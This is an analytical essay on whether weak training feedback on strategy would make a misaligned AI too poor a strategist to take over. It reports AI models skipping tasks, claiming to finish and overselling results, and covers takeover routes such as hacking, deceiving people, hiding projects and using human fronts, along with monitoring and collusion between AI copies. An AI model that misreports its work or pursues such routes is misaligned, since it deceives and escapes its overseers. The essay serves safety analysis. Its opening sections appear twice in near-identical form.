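# Whether weak feedback on strategic skill makes misaligned AI less dangerous

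## The argument that a misaligned AI would be a poor strategist

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn largely through a training program that scores their answers and adjusts the numbers inside the system to make better-scoring answers more likely. Developers can repeat this millions of times for work such as computer programming, where a test shows within seconds whether the code runs. They have no such test for a plan that takes five years to succeed, an attempt to win over people determined to resist, or a decision that comes up only once.

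Some people who worry about AI escaping human control are somewhat reassured that strategy is the skill AI training teaches least, since taking power from humans seems to require it. The *optimistic argument* is that weak feedback leaves a misaligned AI too unreliable a strategist to take over. The *sufficiency reply* is that modest strategic skill would be enough for an AI that also had speed, numbers and technical ability.

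### What the terms mean

*Feedback* is information about how well an action worked, which training or experience can use to improve later actions. A cook who tastes the soup gets feedback at once, while a forester who plants oaks gets it decades later, if at all. The *horizon* is the time between an action and the outcome people judge it by, which is minutes for the soup and most of a lifetime for the oaks. Feedback can be poor even when the horizon is short. After a close election, nobody can say which speech won it, even though the votes came in within the week. There are also *one-shot decisions*, which are high-stakes choices that nobody can rehearse under real conditions or repeat after failure, such as a bank robbery in which the robber can practise only parts of the plan, like driving the getaway car.

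*Strategic skill* is the ability to reach distant goals by planning, persuading and choosing when to act, in a world where other agents respond. Those responses distinguish it from engineering. Unlike an engineer building a bridge over a river, a shopkeeper who cuts prices has to consider how a rival will respond.

A *misaligned AI* is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An AI that is merely bad at its job is not misaligned in this sense. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, contrasts an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. An AI that loses money on shares because it misjudged a price is like the bad presenter. An AI can also have bad aims and pursue them poorly, and the optimistic argument amounts to a hope that misaligned AIs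 will be like this.

*Takeover* means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future that humans cannot reverse. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* uses the word to mean "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". Carlsmith uses it more broadly. Many AI systems might hold power collectively, as humans do over chimpanzees, and they might gain most of it peacefully by selling goods and services people want. He expects misaligned systems to seek power because power helps with nearly any objective. But an AI must first be able to see this, which requires what he calls *strategic awareness*. This means having a good enough model of the world to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from switching it off. Such awareness requires much less than strategic skill,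 since a person can understand that being prime minister would be useful without knowing how to become one.

### Reality corrects beliefs but not aims

The optimistic argument starts from a pessimistic one. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why he expects disaster from AI. One of his reasons is that questions about how the world works, and about which actions bring about which results, have something like a single answer. When a system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, reality "hits back": the training procedure measures the error and adjusts whatever produced it. Prediction errors don't correct a system's aims in the same way, because two systems with the same accurate picture of the world and opposite goals can predict equally well and pass the same tests. His colleague Nate Soares, in *A central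 AI alignment problem* (2022), compares capability to a well that many different kinds of training slide into, because the same lessons about thinking accurately are useful everywhere. Systems in the well can still differ in one respect, which is what they are trying to achieve.

Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection rewarded only leaving descendants, yet it produced humans, who can fly to the Moon but who care about good food and sex for their own sake and invented condoms. Soares expects AI to go the same way in what he calls a "sharp left turn", when a system starts to work well far outside its training conditions but the good behaviour it learned there does not carry over. This is a lot to rest on one case, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that there is only one. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, Steven Byrnes describes the opposite view, that alignment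 generalizes farther than capabilities, but mostly sides with the pessimists.

Whatever the truth about aims, the part about capability holds only where there is a right answer and something pushes the learner towards it. Physicians bled their patients for some two thousand years. There was a right answer about whether bleeding helps a fever, but patients recovered or died for many reasons, so the error never showed clearly enough to stop the practice. Strategy seems to be full of questions of this kind. There is a fact about whether a given general would side with mutineers, for example, but no training program has ever scored an AI on it. If AIs become capable by being corrected, they should be less capable at strategic questions where they get little correction.

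Yudkowsky comes close to granting this. Elsewhere in the MIRI list he observes that nobody can train an AI through a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, and that an AI sent to destroy the world's advanced computer chips would not get a thousand failed tries, because people would notice. A system able to do such things must therefore have abilities that generalize far beyond the conditions in which it learned them. He assumes that someone will build one. The optimist infers from the same requirement that a system whose abilities do not generalize that far cannot do these things, so its bad aims matter less.

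### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the optimistic argument runs:

1. Strategic skill, like other skills, grows with feedback.
2. Takeover needs long plans, persuasion of people who resist it, and one-shot decisions.
3. AI systems get little feedback on any of these.
4. Nothing else supplies the missing skill.
5. Therefore a misaligned AI would be an unreliable strategist exactly where takeover requires strategy.

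The conclusion is about how reliably a misaligned AI's plans would work, so a plan could still succeed by luck. The conclusion still matters because small chances of failure compound over a long plan. If a plan needs ten steps to succeed, and each independently has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 35% chance. At 80% per step, it has about an 11% chance. A planner that notices a failed step and recovers will do better than this.

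The natural evidence for premise 1 is a comparison of how well AI systems do on work that is easy to check and on work that is not. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI systems are especially good at AI research, in part because its results are easy to verify and a system can improve on them step by step. He added that the companies are also trying very hard to make them good at it, which makes the effect of feedback hard to separate from the effect of effort. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reported his experience with work that is harder to check. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, since replaced by newer models, and found that they skipped parts of large tasks, claimed to have finished and oversold the result. This happened mainly on work that a program could not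 easily check, and on conceptual writing they seemed barely to try. These are one heavy user's observations, on tasks chosen near the limit of what the systems could do. He thought there was about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be much reduced within a year, but that something like it was very likely to persist on tasks where experts themselves disagree about what good work looks like.

I don't think this is enough to confirm premise 1, because Greenblatt mainly blames grading that rewards the appearance of success.

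## The argument that a misaligned AI would be a poor strategist

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn largely by correction. A system produces an answer, and a training program scores it and adjusts the numbers inside the system so that better-scoring answers become more likely. Developers can repeat this process millions of times for work such as computer programming, where a test shows within seconds whether the code runs. They have no such test for a plan that takes five years to carry out, an attempt to persuade people who are determined to resist, or a decision that comes up only once.

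Some people who worry about AI escaping human control find weak feedback on strategic skill somewhat reassuring. Taking power from humans seems to require strategy, which is the skill AI training develops least. The *optimistic argument* is that weak feedback leaves a misaligned AI too unreliable a strategist to take over. The *sufficiency reply* is that modest strategic skill would be enough for an AI that also had speed, numbers and technical ability.

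### What the terms mean

*Feedback* is information about how well an action worked, which training or experience can use to improve later actions. The *horizon* is the time between an action and the outcome by which people judge it. It is minutes for a cook who tastes the soup and decades for a forester who plants oaks and may never see the result. A long horizon weakens feedback, but feedback can also be poor when the horizon is short. After a close election, nobody can tell which speech won it, even though the votes came in within the week. *One-shot decisions* are high-stakes choices that nobody can rehearse under real conditions or repeat after failure, such as a bank robbery, where the robber can practise only parts of the plan, like driving the getaway car.

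*Strategic skill* is the ability to reach distant goals by planning, persuading and choosing when to act, in a world of other agents who respond. Those responses set it apart from engineering. Unlike a bridge builder, a shopkeeper who cuts prices has to consider how a rival will react.

A *misaligned AI* is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This is different from an AI that is bad at its job. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) contrasts an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. An AI that loses money on shares because it misjudged a price is like the bad presenter. A misaligned AI could also be bad at carrying out its plans, and the optimistic argument amounts to a hope that it will be.

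*Takeover* means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future that humans cannot reverse. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* uses the word for "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". Carlsmith's broader account includes cases where many AI systems hold power collectively, as humans do over chimpanzees, and they might get most of it peacefully, by selling goods and services people want. He expects misaligned systems to seek power because power helps with nearly any objective. But an AI must first be able to see this, which requires what he calls *strategic awareness*. A strategically aware AI models the world well enough to judge, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from switching it off. This takes much less than strategic skill, since an AI could understand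 that power would be useful without being able to get it.

### Reality corrects beliefs but not aims

The optimistic argument builds on a pessimistic one. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave his reasons for expecting disaster. One is that questions about how the world works, and about which actions bring about which results, have something like a single answer. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and reality "hits back": the training procedure measures the error and adjusts whatever produced it. Training doesn't correct aims in this way. Two systems with the same accurate picture of the world and opposite goals can predict equally well and pass the same tests, so their errors give training no basis for favoring one over the other. *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Yudkowsky's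 colleague Nate Soares, compares capability to a well that many kinds of training slide into, because the same lessons about thinking accurately are useful everywhere. In this picture, only the system's goal is left open.

Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection rewarded only leaving descendants, but it produced humans, who can fly to the Moon, care about good food and sex for their own sake, and invented condoms. Soares expects something similar to happen with AI. In what he calls a "sharp left turn", a system starts to work well far outside the conditions of its training, but the good behaviour it learned there does not carry over. This is a lot to conclude from one case, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that there is only one. The claim is also disputed. Steven Byrnes's review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, presents the opposite view, that alignment generalizes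 farther than capabilities, though Byrnes mostly sides with the pessimists.

Whether or not the argument is right about aims, its claim about capability holds only where there is a right answer and something pushes the learner towards it. Physicians bled their patients for some two thousand years. Whether bleeding helps a fever had a right answer, but patients recovered or died for many reasons, so the error never showed clearly enough to stop the practice. Many strategic questions seem to be like this. There is a fact about whether a given general would side with mutineers, but a training program has no way to score an AI's guess about it. If correction is what builds capability, an AI should be weak at questions like these, where it gets little correction.

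Yudkowsky comes close to granting this elsewhere in the MIRI list. He observes that nobody can train an AI on a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, and that an AI sent to burn the world's advanced computer chips would not get a thousand failed tries, because people would notice. A system able to do such things must therefore have abilities that generalize far beyond the conditions in which it learned them. He expects someone to build such a system. The optimist argues from the same premise that a system whose abilities do not generalize that far cannot do these things, so its bad aims matter less.

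### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the optimistic argument runs:

1. Strategic skill, like other skills, grows with feedback.
2. Takeover needs long plans, persuasion of people who resist it, and one-shot decisions.
3. AI systems get little feedback on any of these.
4. Nothing else supplies the missing skill.
5. Therefore a misaligned AI would be an unreliable strategist exactly where takeover requires strategy.

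The argument concludes that a misaligned AI would be an unreliable strategist, but it could still succeed by luck. Unreliability is a serious handicap because small chances of failure add up over a long plan. If a plan needs ten independent steps to succeed and each has a 90% chance, the plan has about a 35% chance of working. If each step has an 80% chance, that falls to about 11%. A planner that notices failed steps and recovers from them will do better.

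One way to assess premise 1 is to compare how AI systems do on work that is easy to check and work that is not. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI systems are especially good at AI research, in part because its results are easy to verify and a system can improve on them step by step. He added that the companies are trying very hard to make them good at it, so this example does not separate the effect of feedback from that of effort. In April 2026 he reported in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that the models he used skipped parts of large tasks, claimed to have finished and oversold the result. He had worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The problems arose mainly on work that a program could not easily check, and on conceptual writing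 the models seemed barely to try. This is one heavy user's experience, on tasks near the limit of what the systems could do. He thought there was about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be much reduced within a year, but that something like it would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree.

Greenblatt mainly blames this on grading that rewards the appearance of success, so his diagnosis does not confirm premise 1. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Redwood Research's analysis of AI systems that aim above all to score well, gives two possible explanations for sloppy work. A system may try only in ways that somebody might check, or it may lack useful rules of thumb for such work even when it does try, because it had too little training feedback. Only the second explanation supports the optimist's case, because under the first, an AI that does careless strategic work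 for its users might do careful work on a project of its own. The more informative tests are therefore ones where the outcome eventually yields a score and the system has reason to do its best, such as forecasts of real events, negotiations and war games.

Premise 2 is about what takeover involves, and the evidence for it has to come from history and from what misbehaving AI agents have done. Carlsmith's list of routes to power includes hacking, acquiring computing power, making or stealing money, paying or deceiving people, influencing politics and developing weapons. Some of these, such as breaking into a computer network, give quick, clear feedback. He also counts a system as potentially dangerous if it outperforms the best humans at *some* set of tasks that bring power, and hacking or engineering might qualify without any gift for persuasion. But he points out that research and manufacturing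 can need laboratories, workers and time, all of which are hard to hide. Keeping a large project secret for months and judging when to reveal it take strategic skill. So premise 2 probably holds in some form, though a technically gifted AI might need much less of that skill than the wording suggests.

How much feedback AI systems get on strategy (premise 3) depends on what their developers train them on, which can change. Evidence on this premise comes from training practice and from theory about how learners cope with delayed and noisy outcomes. Redwood Research considers strategy and safety research harder to check than most AI development, where developers can run an experiment and see whether a score went up. But it also expects AI systems that do much of that development to keep learning from their work after release. An AI that managed a business for three years and kept what it learned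 would have received feedback on its strategy, though slowly. Premise 3 therefore holds only for a period, and nobody knows how long that will be.

An AI might gain strategic skill from at least three other sources, and premise 4 holds only if none of them is enough. The first is human writing, which includes centuries of histories, memoirs and manuals of statecraft, although Yudkowsky himself doubts that words capture more than the surface of the thinking behind them. The second is self-play, in which a system practises against copies of itself. The program AlphaZero used it to surpass all human knowledge of Go in about a day, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. The third is transfer from short tasks to long ones, which Soares expects because humans reached the Moon even though evolution had not selected them for rocket engineering.

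The Moon example supports both sides. Nobody bred humans to be rocket engineers, but the engineers did blow up many rockets, and their general intelligence let them learn fast from the explosions. Carlsmith likewise notes that an AI trying to gain new capabilities may need trial and error, some of it at the pace of the real world. Even so, premise 4 looks like the weakest of the four, because it is a sweeping negative claim that a partial contribution from any one of these sources would weaken. The most direct evidence on it comes from testing AI systems on strategic tasks that are unlike anything in their training.

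### How skilled, against whom, and how skilled is enough

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is about *absolute* skill, meaning how good the AI's plans are by a fixed standard, such as how often its forecasts come true. Takeover is a contest, so *relative* skill also matters, meaning how the AI compares with whoever is trying to stop it. Carlsmith says success depends on both the system's own capability and the strength of the opposition, and he adds that outperforming the best individual humans does not mean outperforming the best human organisations with the best technology. That technology will include AI, a point central to Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. But the defenders also get weak feedback, because no government has ever put down an AI takeover, and a government that failed to do so could not learn from the failure. If weak feedback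 lowers both sides' skill equally, their relative skill does not change.

*Required* skill is different again, since a weak chess player who may move twice each turn can beat a far stronger one. This is roughly the sufficiency reply, and Holden Karnofsky's argument from the number of AI copies is one version of it. Being the better strategist can also be insufficient. Carlsmith remarks that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice.

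Each question needs different evidence. Forecasting scores measure absolute skill, while war games and persuasion contests against people measure relative skill. The evidence on required skill is mostly historical cases in which outmatched attackers won, along with calculations of how much skill speed and numbers can replace. An AI that loses every war game to experienced officers is the worse strategist under the game's rules, which usually give both sides the same number of moves.

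## Theory: why long-range strategy is hard to learn and may pay little

An AI might lack an edge in long-range strategy for either of two reasons. The skill may be hard to learn, because results come late and rarely, and are hard to separate from the effects of other events. Or it may give little advantage even to those who have it, because the world is too unpredictable for elaborate plans to beat simple ones. If strategy is only hard to learn, an AI that somehow learned it would be formidable in a takeover attempt. If it gives little advantage, learning it would not help such an attempt much, and lacking it would not be much of a handicap.

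### Late results and unclear causes

The *credit assignment problem* is the difficulty of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. Suppose a company goes bankrupt in its fifth year. Its managers made hundreds of decisions in that time, many of them sound, and they cannot tell from the bankruptcy alone which ones were bad. Nor can they rerun the five years with a different pricing decision to find out. Programmers face a milder form of the problem because when a test fails, they can change one line, run the test again and see whether that line was at fault.

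The problem arises for AI systems in *reinforcement learning*, where a system tries out actions and the training program makes the ones that led to reward more likely. If the only reward comes at the end of a long sequence of actions, the simplest methods reinforce every action in a successful sequence, including the useless and harmful ones. These mistakes average out over enough sequences, because harmful actions are more common in sequences that fail.

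Learning long-range strategy may take a very large number of attempts. Barak and Edelman, two computer scientists writing in November 2022, suggest that the useful signal can shrink exponentially as the time horizon grows. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, most long attempts fail, and the learner has almost no successes to study. With a 1% risk per step, only about one in 23,000 attempts of 1,000 steps survives to the end. AlphaZero got around this problem because chess and Go allow few legal moves, and because a program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which nobody can do after a failed coup.

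Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding signs of progress along the way, such as monthly sales, but these signs can mislead. A chess program rewarded for every capture would be slow to learn that giving up its queen can win the game, and a firm can raise its sales for years by selling at a loss.

### How many trials it takes

The number of attempts a learner needs depends on the size of the difference it is trying to detect. Suppose one option succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and ask for an 80% chance (the "power") of noticing a real one. The number of trials needed for each option is then roughly

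n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. With 0.50 and 0.55 this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or roughly 1,600 trials per option. A developer comparing two ways of writing a program can run all 3,200 tests before lunch. A government that faced the choice once a year would need about 3,200 years, so to have an answer today it would have had to start in the Bronze Age.

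The number of trials needed rises with the inverse square of the difference, so large differences are far easier to detect. Telling a 50% success rate from 70% takes a little over 90 trials per option, while telling 50% from 51% takes about 39,000. A learner can therefore weed out blunders through experience long before it can tell a good strategy from a slightly better one.

A learner also doesn't have to meet a scientist's standard of proof. Someone who tries each option 20 times and then sticks with whichever is ahead will pick the better one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But at one decision a year, those 40 trials would take a whole career, and the estimate assumes that the question stays the same throughout.

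### Many copies, one world

Running an AI as thousands of copies solves the shortage of trials in programming, because the copies can work on separate machines and one copy's failure doesn't affect another's. It helps less when the same events affect every copy. If a thousand copies each open a café in the same city in the same year, a recession hurts all of them at once, and they learn mostly about that one recession.

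If the correlation between any two outcomes is ρ, then by a standard statistical correction, n outcomes carry about as much information about the success rate as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand cafés give about as much information as ten independent trials, and so do a million. The copies could still compare two menus side by side, since the recession affects both, but they would learn only which menu sells better in a recession. They would also be taking customers from one another.

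Some acts, such as a coup attempt, can't be repeated under the same conditions. After one attempt, the government arrests people, moves its troops and watches for another. Developers can make the trials independent by giving each copy of an AI its own simulated government, but the copies then learn the rules of the simulation. If simulated generals side with mutineers more often than real ones do, the copies will overestimate how often this happens, and even ten million runs will only make the wrong estimate more precise.

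### Long horizons in reinforcement-learning theory

One would expect mathematicians to have shown that longer plans always take more data to learn. In fact they have shown that, under the right conditions, the length of the plan makes no difference. They measure a learner's progress by its *regret*, the total reward it has missed, over all its attempts, compared with the best possible way of acting. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, proved that the regret of their algorithm grows no faster than

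√(SAK) + S⁸A³

if one ignores constants and logarithms. S is the number of situations the learner can be in, A the number of actions open to it, and K the number of attempts. The length of each attempt does not appear. After enough attempts, the algorithm learns long plans about as fast as any algorithm can learn problems where each attempt is a single choice.

This is possible because the rules of the learner's world are the same at every step, so what it learns on day 3 still holds on day 300. A long attempt therefore provides many observations of the same few rules. The proof also uses the fact that, when rewards are never negative, the value of being in a given situation never rises as the end approaches. This makes it possible to group the many time steps into a limited number of cases.

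The conditions are very different from those in politics. The learner has a finite list of situations, knows in advance what earns reward, can earn at most 1 in total per attempt, and gets a fresh start every time. Even then, the guarantee can be weak. With ten situations and two actions, S⁸A³ is 800 million, and since an attempt can lose at most 1, the bound is uninformative until the learner has made about that many attempts. This is a worst-case guarantee, and actual learning may be much faster. An older algorithm has a far smaller term in place of S⁸A³, though its regret grows slightly with the horizon.

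A different requirement applies to every algorithm. To come within ε of the best possible reward, a learner needs on the order of SA/ε² attempts, where S is the number of situations and A is the number of actions. With ten situations, two actions and an ε of 0.05, that is about 8,000 attempts. As in the trial calculation, the difference is squared in the denominator, so halving ε quadruples the number of attempts. In theory this number depends little on the length of the plan, but each attempt at a five-year plan still takes five years.

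The favourable result no longer holds when the rules change from step to step. Zhou and colleagues note that regret must then generally grow with the square root of the horizon, so the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. A contest against people who change their defences after each move looks more like this case, or a harder one.

Most horizon-free results cover worlds with either a small table of possible situations or a simple linear structure, according to *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025). The paper contributes a horizon-free guarantee for offline learning, in which the learner studies a record of past attempts without making any of its own. This is the closest the theory comes to learning strategy from history books, but the guarantee requires a finite list of candidate accounts of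 how the world works, which historians don't have.

An AI could perhaps learn strategy on the job instead. Barak and Edelman doubt that this would add much. They estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) a year, while a future AI would be trained on roughly a trillion. They equate that training to five million years of work, though their figures give 500,000. Either way, an executive may learn more from the news that a merger has failed than from a page of web text, and counting tokens ignores that difference.

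The difficulty applies to learning by trial and error. No human strategist had 1,600 independent trials of anything important, yet some were better than others. Skill must therefore also come from other sources, such as reading and transfer from similar cases. In reply to the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that systems trained only on short tasks already understood a good deal about how events unfold over longer periods.

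### Why strategic skill might pay little

Barak and Edelman put more weight on the other claim, that long-range skill has diminishing returns. They use weather forecasting as their example. Detailed simulation of the atmosphere easily beats historical averages for tomorrow's forecast, but tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until, after some days, the simulation does no better than the averages. Systems in which small errors grow this way are called *chaotic*. They expect economies and politics, with their many unpredictable people, to be similar in practice, so that beyond some horizon a brilliant forecaster and a sensible one would rely on the same rules of thumb.

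If so, AI would have its largest advantage in medium-term work such as engineering, where problems are hard but somebody can check the product. They illustrate this with two ways of using AI to run a company. An *AI adviser* recommends selling a product at a loss and explains that this will raise market share, which the human chief executive can understand and later check. An *AI chief executive* follows a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves can justify. The board would have to follow it blindly for years to get any benefit. They see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, and doubt that a sensible board would trust one.

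One commenter on the essay thought this overestimated how much a human executive can read. Jeff Bezos might read a thousand pages of reports a day, all of them summaries by other people, while an AI could read tens of millions of times more of Amazon's raw data and notice patterns that no summary contains. If advisory systems did this work for him, they would in effect be making the decisions, and he would only be approving them. This is a serious problem for the adviser model, because the human has an independent role only as long as the summaries leave something important to decide.

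The essay's conclusion about takeover depends on the adviser model. The essay argues that a misaligned AI with long-term plans would face people with short-term AI tools that write secure software, look for intrusions and watch other AI systems, rather than humanity as it is today. It argues that humans could lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were much more powerful in key fields than AIs without them, which it considers unlikely.

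Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, answered that defenders must first be able to tell their tools what to do. Barak thought computer security was a fair example of a well-specified task, since people already catalogue and score vulnerabilities. Kosoy pointed out that even a formal proof of security covers only the model of the machine, so an attacker may exploit the hardware. She also asked how anyone would verify that defences against biological weapons were foolproof. The tools probably help most where attack and defence are both technical. It is less clear what task a city council would give them if it suspected someone was slowly buying influence over it.

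### The test scores of Swedish leaders

The essay's most concrete evidence comes from Sweden, where the army tested the cognitive ability of young men for decades. Barak and Edelman use figures from Dal Bó and colleagues to compare men who later entered different occupations. Earnings are in thousands of Swedish kronor a year.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Earnings |
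|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors outscore the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, the authors argue, leaders would score in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

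Several commenters replied that this doesn't follow if leadership also takes charm, stamina, connections and luck. For example, if companies picked the top one in a thousand men by adding up sixteen independent, equally important traits, those men would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only 3.4 divided by the square root of sixteen, or about 0.84, on each trait. That is almost exactly the Swedish chief executives' score. Higher intelligence would improve every candidate's chances, but the chosen men would still be only moderately bright on average.

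The same arithmetic also partly supports the essay's argument. In that example, intelligence is one-sixteenth of what makes a leader, so the figures count against the idea that raw intellect dominates leadership among humans. But we can't infer from them what would happen with a mind far outside the human range.

The table also shows a pattern that fits the essay badly. Chief executives' average score rises from 5.8 in the smallest firms to 6.2 in medium-sized ones and 6.7 in the largest, where plans presumably run longer and involve more people. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, another study of the Swedish data, also found that scores rise with a company's assets and its chief executive's pay, though not by very much. In the discussion after the essay, Edelman agreed that the comparison might be its weakest part, but added that even if cleverer executives did better, short-term AI tools might make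 up for the whole difference.

### Does the world settle down?

Kosoy also disputed the use of chaos theory. Many chaotic systems stay within limits and settle into a fixed long-run pattern. The weather is roughly like this. Today's temperature doesn't help predict the temperature on this date in ten years, but the climate average does. Wealth and technology haven't behaved this way. Both have kept growing for centuries, and any physical limit is far off. An agent that builds up resources early may therefore keep its advantage.

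Barak replied that one can split the future into a trend and a chaotic part. A simple rule predicts the trend, such as economic growth, about as well as a complicated one does, and the chaotic part amounts to noise over the long run. Since complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, he expected simple rules to do better. Kosoy wanted a more rigorous version before accepting this, and argued that a planner can start from slow processes, which stay predictable for longer, and work back to the faster ones that influence them.

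Neither of them proved the point. Barak's reply works better for a forecaster than for someone who can act. A captain can say which port her ship will be in a month from now because she corrects the course every day, though nobody could predict where the ship would be if it were abandoned. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives a similar example from pinball. No intelligence can predict the ball's path after a few bounces, but a player can still do better by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

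AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, accepted only part of the essay's claim. It argued that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system, and knowing when to use them, can be difficult, but that chaos reduces the extra benefit of each further bit of intelligence. The group concluded that the gap between humans and a much more intelligent AI may be smaller than people expect, but that the essay had not shown the gap to be close to zero. It thought people with narrow AI tools were unlikely to compete successfully with a superintelligent system.

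### Intelligence and power

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the more basic assumption that intelligence brings power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because of what other people discovered, built and organised. She adds that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

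She also finds only a weak link between intelligence and power in everyday life. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI might start with none of them. People who can't check an AI's aims have a reason to give a job to someone else even when the AI would do it slightly better.

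Barak also argued that voters choose leaders partly for sharing their interests, so an AI would have to be far better than its human rivals to overcome voters' distrust. Kosoy replied that the AI might pose as a human, or offer a human money and status to act as its front. This would avoid the distrust, but the AI would then have to keep a secret and manage an accomplice, both of which take strategic skill.

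Despite her doubts, Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing society's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another, the same advantages that put Bob ahead of Alice. She also thinks there is probably a lot of room to improve on human ability, although some tasks leave little room because they are easy or because the future is too chaotic. In a contest, however, a small improvement can still help even when both sides are already very good.

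Takeover would be a contest, which is a problem for the claim that strategic skill brings little advantage. Two generals may both be very bad at predicting a war three years ahead, but the one who can predict a week further than the other can still win it. The diminishing returns that Barak and Edelman describe apply to distant forecasts, while a campaign for power also involves many short-term ones, such as whether a guard will take a bribe or a vote will pass later that week.

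Where strategic skill makes little difference, the outcome depends on other things, such as who holds property, weapons and public offices. At present that favours humans, who hold nearly all of these. It would be less reassuring once AI systems ran much of the economy, because they could then have enough power to win even if they were poor strategists.

### Barak's later view

Barak has since joined OpenAI's alignment team, while remaining a professor at Harvard. In March 2026 he wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory) that AI capabilities were still improving exponentially. He thought this was most visible in the research organisation METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. He added that alignment was also improving, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The METR tasks are mostly technical, with checkable results, so the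 trend is more relevant to engineering than to the strategy he doubted in 2022.

Barak still distrusts long-range plans. In comments from 2026, he advised safety researchers to look for measurable benefits within a few years, because the future beyond that is "extremely uncertain". But he now gives a different reason for confidence about today's systems. He says they do the task they are given and have no lasting agenda of their own, so one copy can monitor another without the two conspiring. He thinks two developments would undermine this. Models might come to pursue the same long-term goals whether they are doing the work or checking it, or developers might replace many separate copies, each with limited information, with a single AI that talks to everyone and remembers everything.

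## Theory: why modest strategic skill might be enough

In a 2022 comment, Paul Christiano agreed with much of Barak and Edelman's essay. He accepted that AI systems would probably do best on short, well-defined decisions, and like Barak and Edelman, he doubted that an AI would outwit humanity through elaborate strategy. He still put the chance of disaster at roughly 10–20%, partly because he thought an AI with human or even subhuman long-range planning could be dangerous. Four things might make up for mediocre strategy: a very large number of copies, speed, technical skill, and the combined effect of many systems that each misbehave in a small way.

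### Numbers

Holden Karnofsky made the argument from numbers in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, much as developing Windows cost Microsoft far more than running it costs a user. A company that has just trained its first human-level AI therefore has the hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumed about 10³⁰ calculations for training and about 10¹⁴ a second for running one copy. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year on the same computing power is

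10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million

Karnofsky wrote of several hundred million AI copies, which he said would be 5–10% the size of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. He expected the number to grow as the copies earned money to rent more hardware and found ways for each copy to use less.

The result depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to train the AI compared with running a copy. If running a copy takes ten times as much as he assumed, perhaps because the AI reasons at length before it acts, the number falls from 300 million to 30 million. He also assumed that one AI could do anything a person working remotely can do, that it would arrive around 2036, and that its owner would use all the training hardware to run it. It isn't obvious how a company would find projects for 300 million AI workers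 or check their work. He stipulated that the AIs wanted to overthrow humanity and would work together to do it, because he was asking only whether they could.

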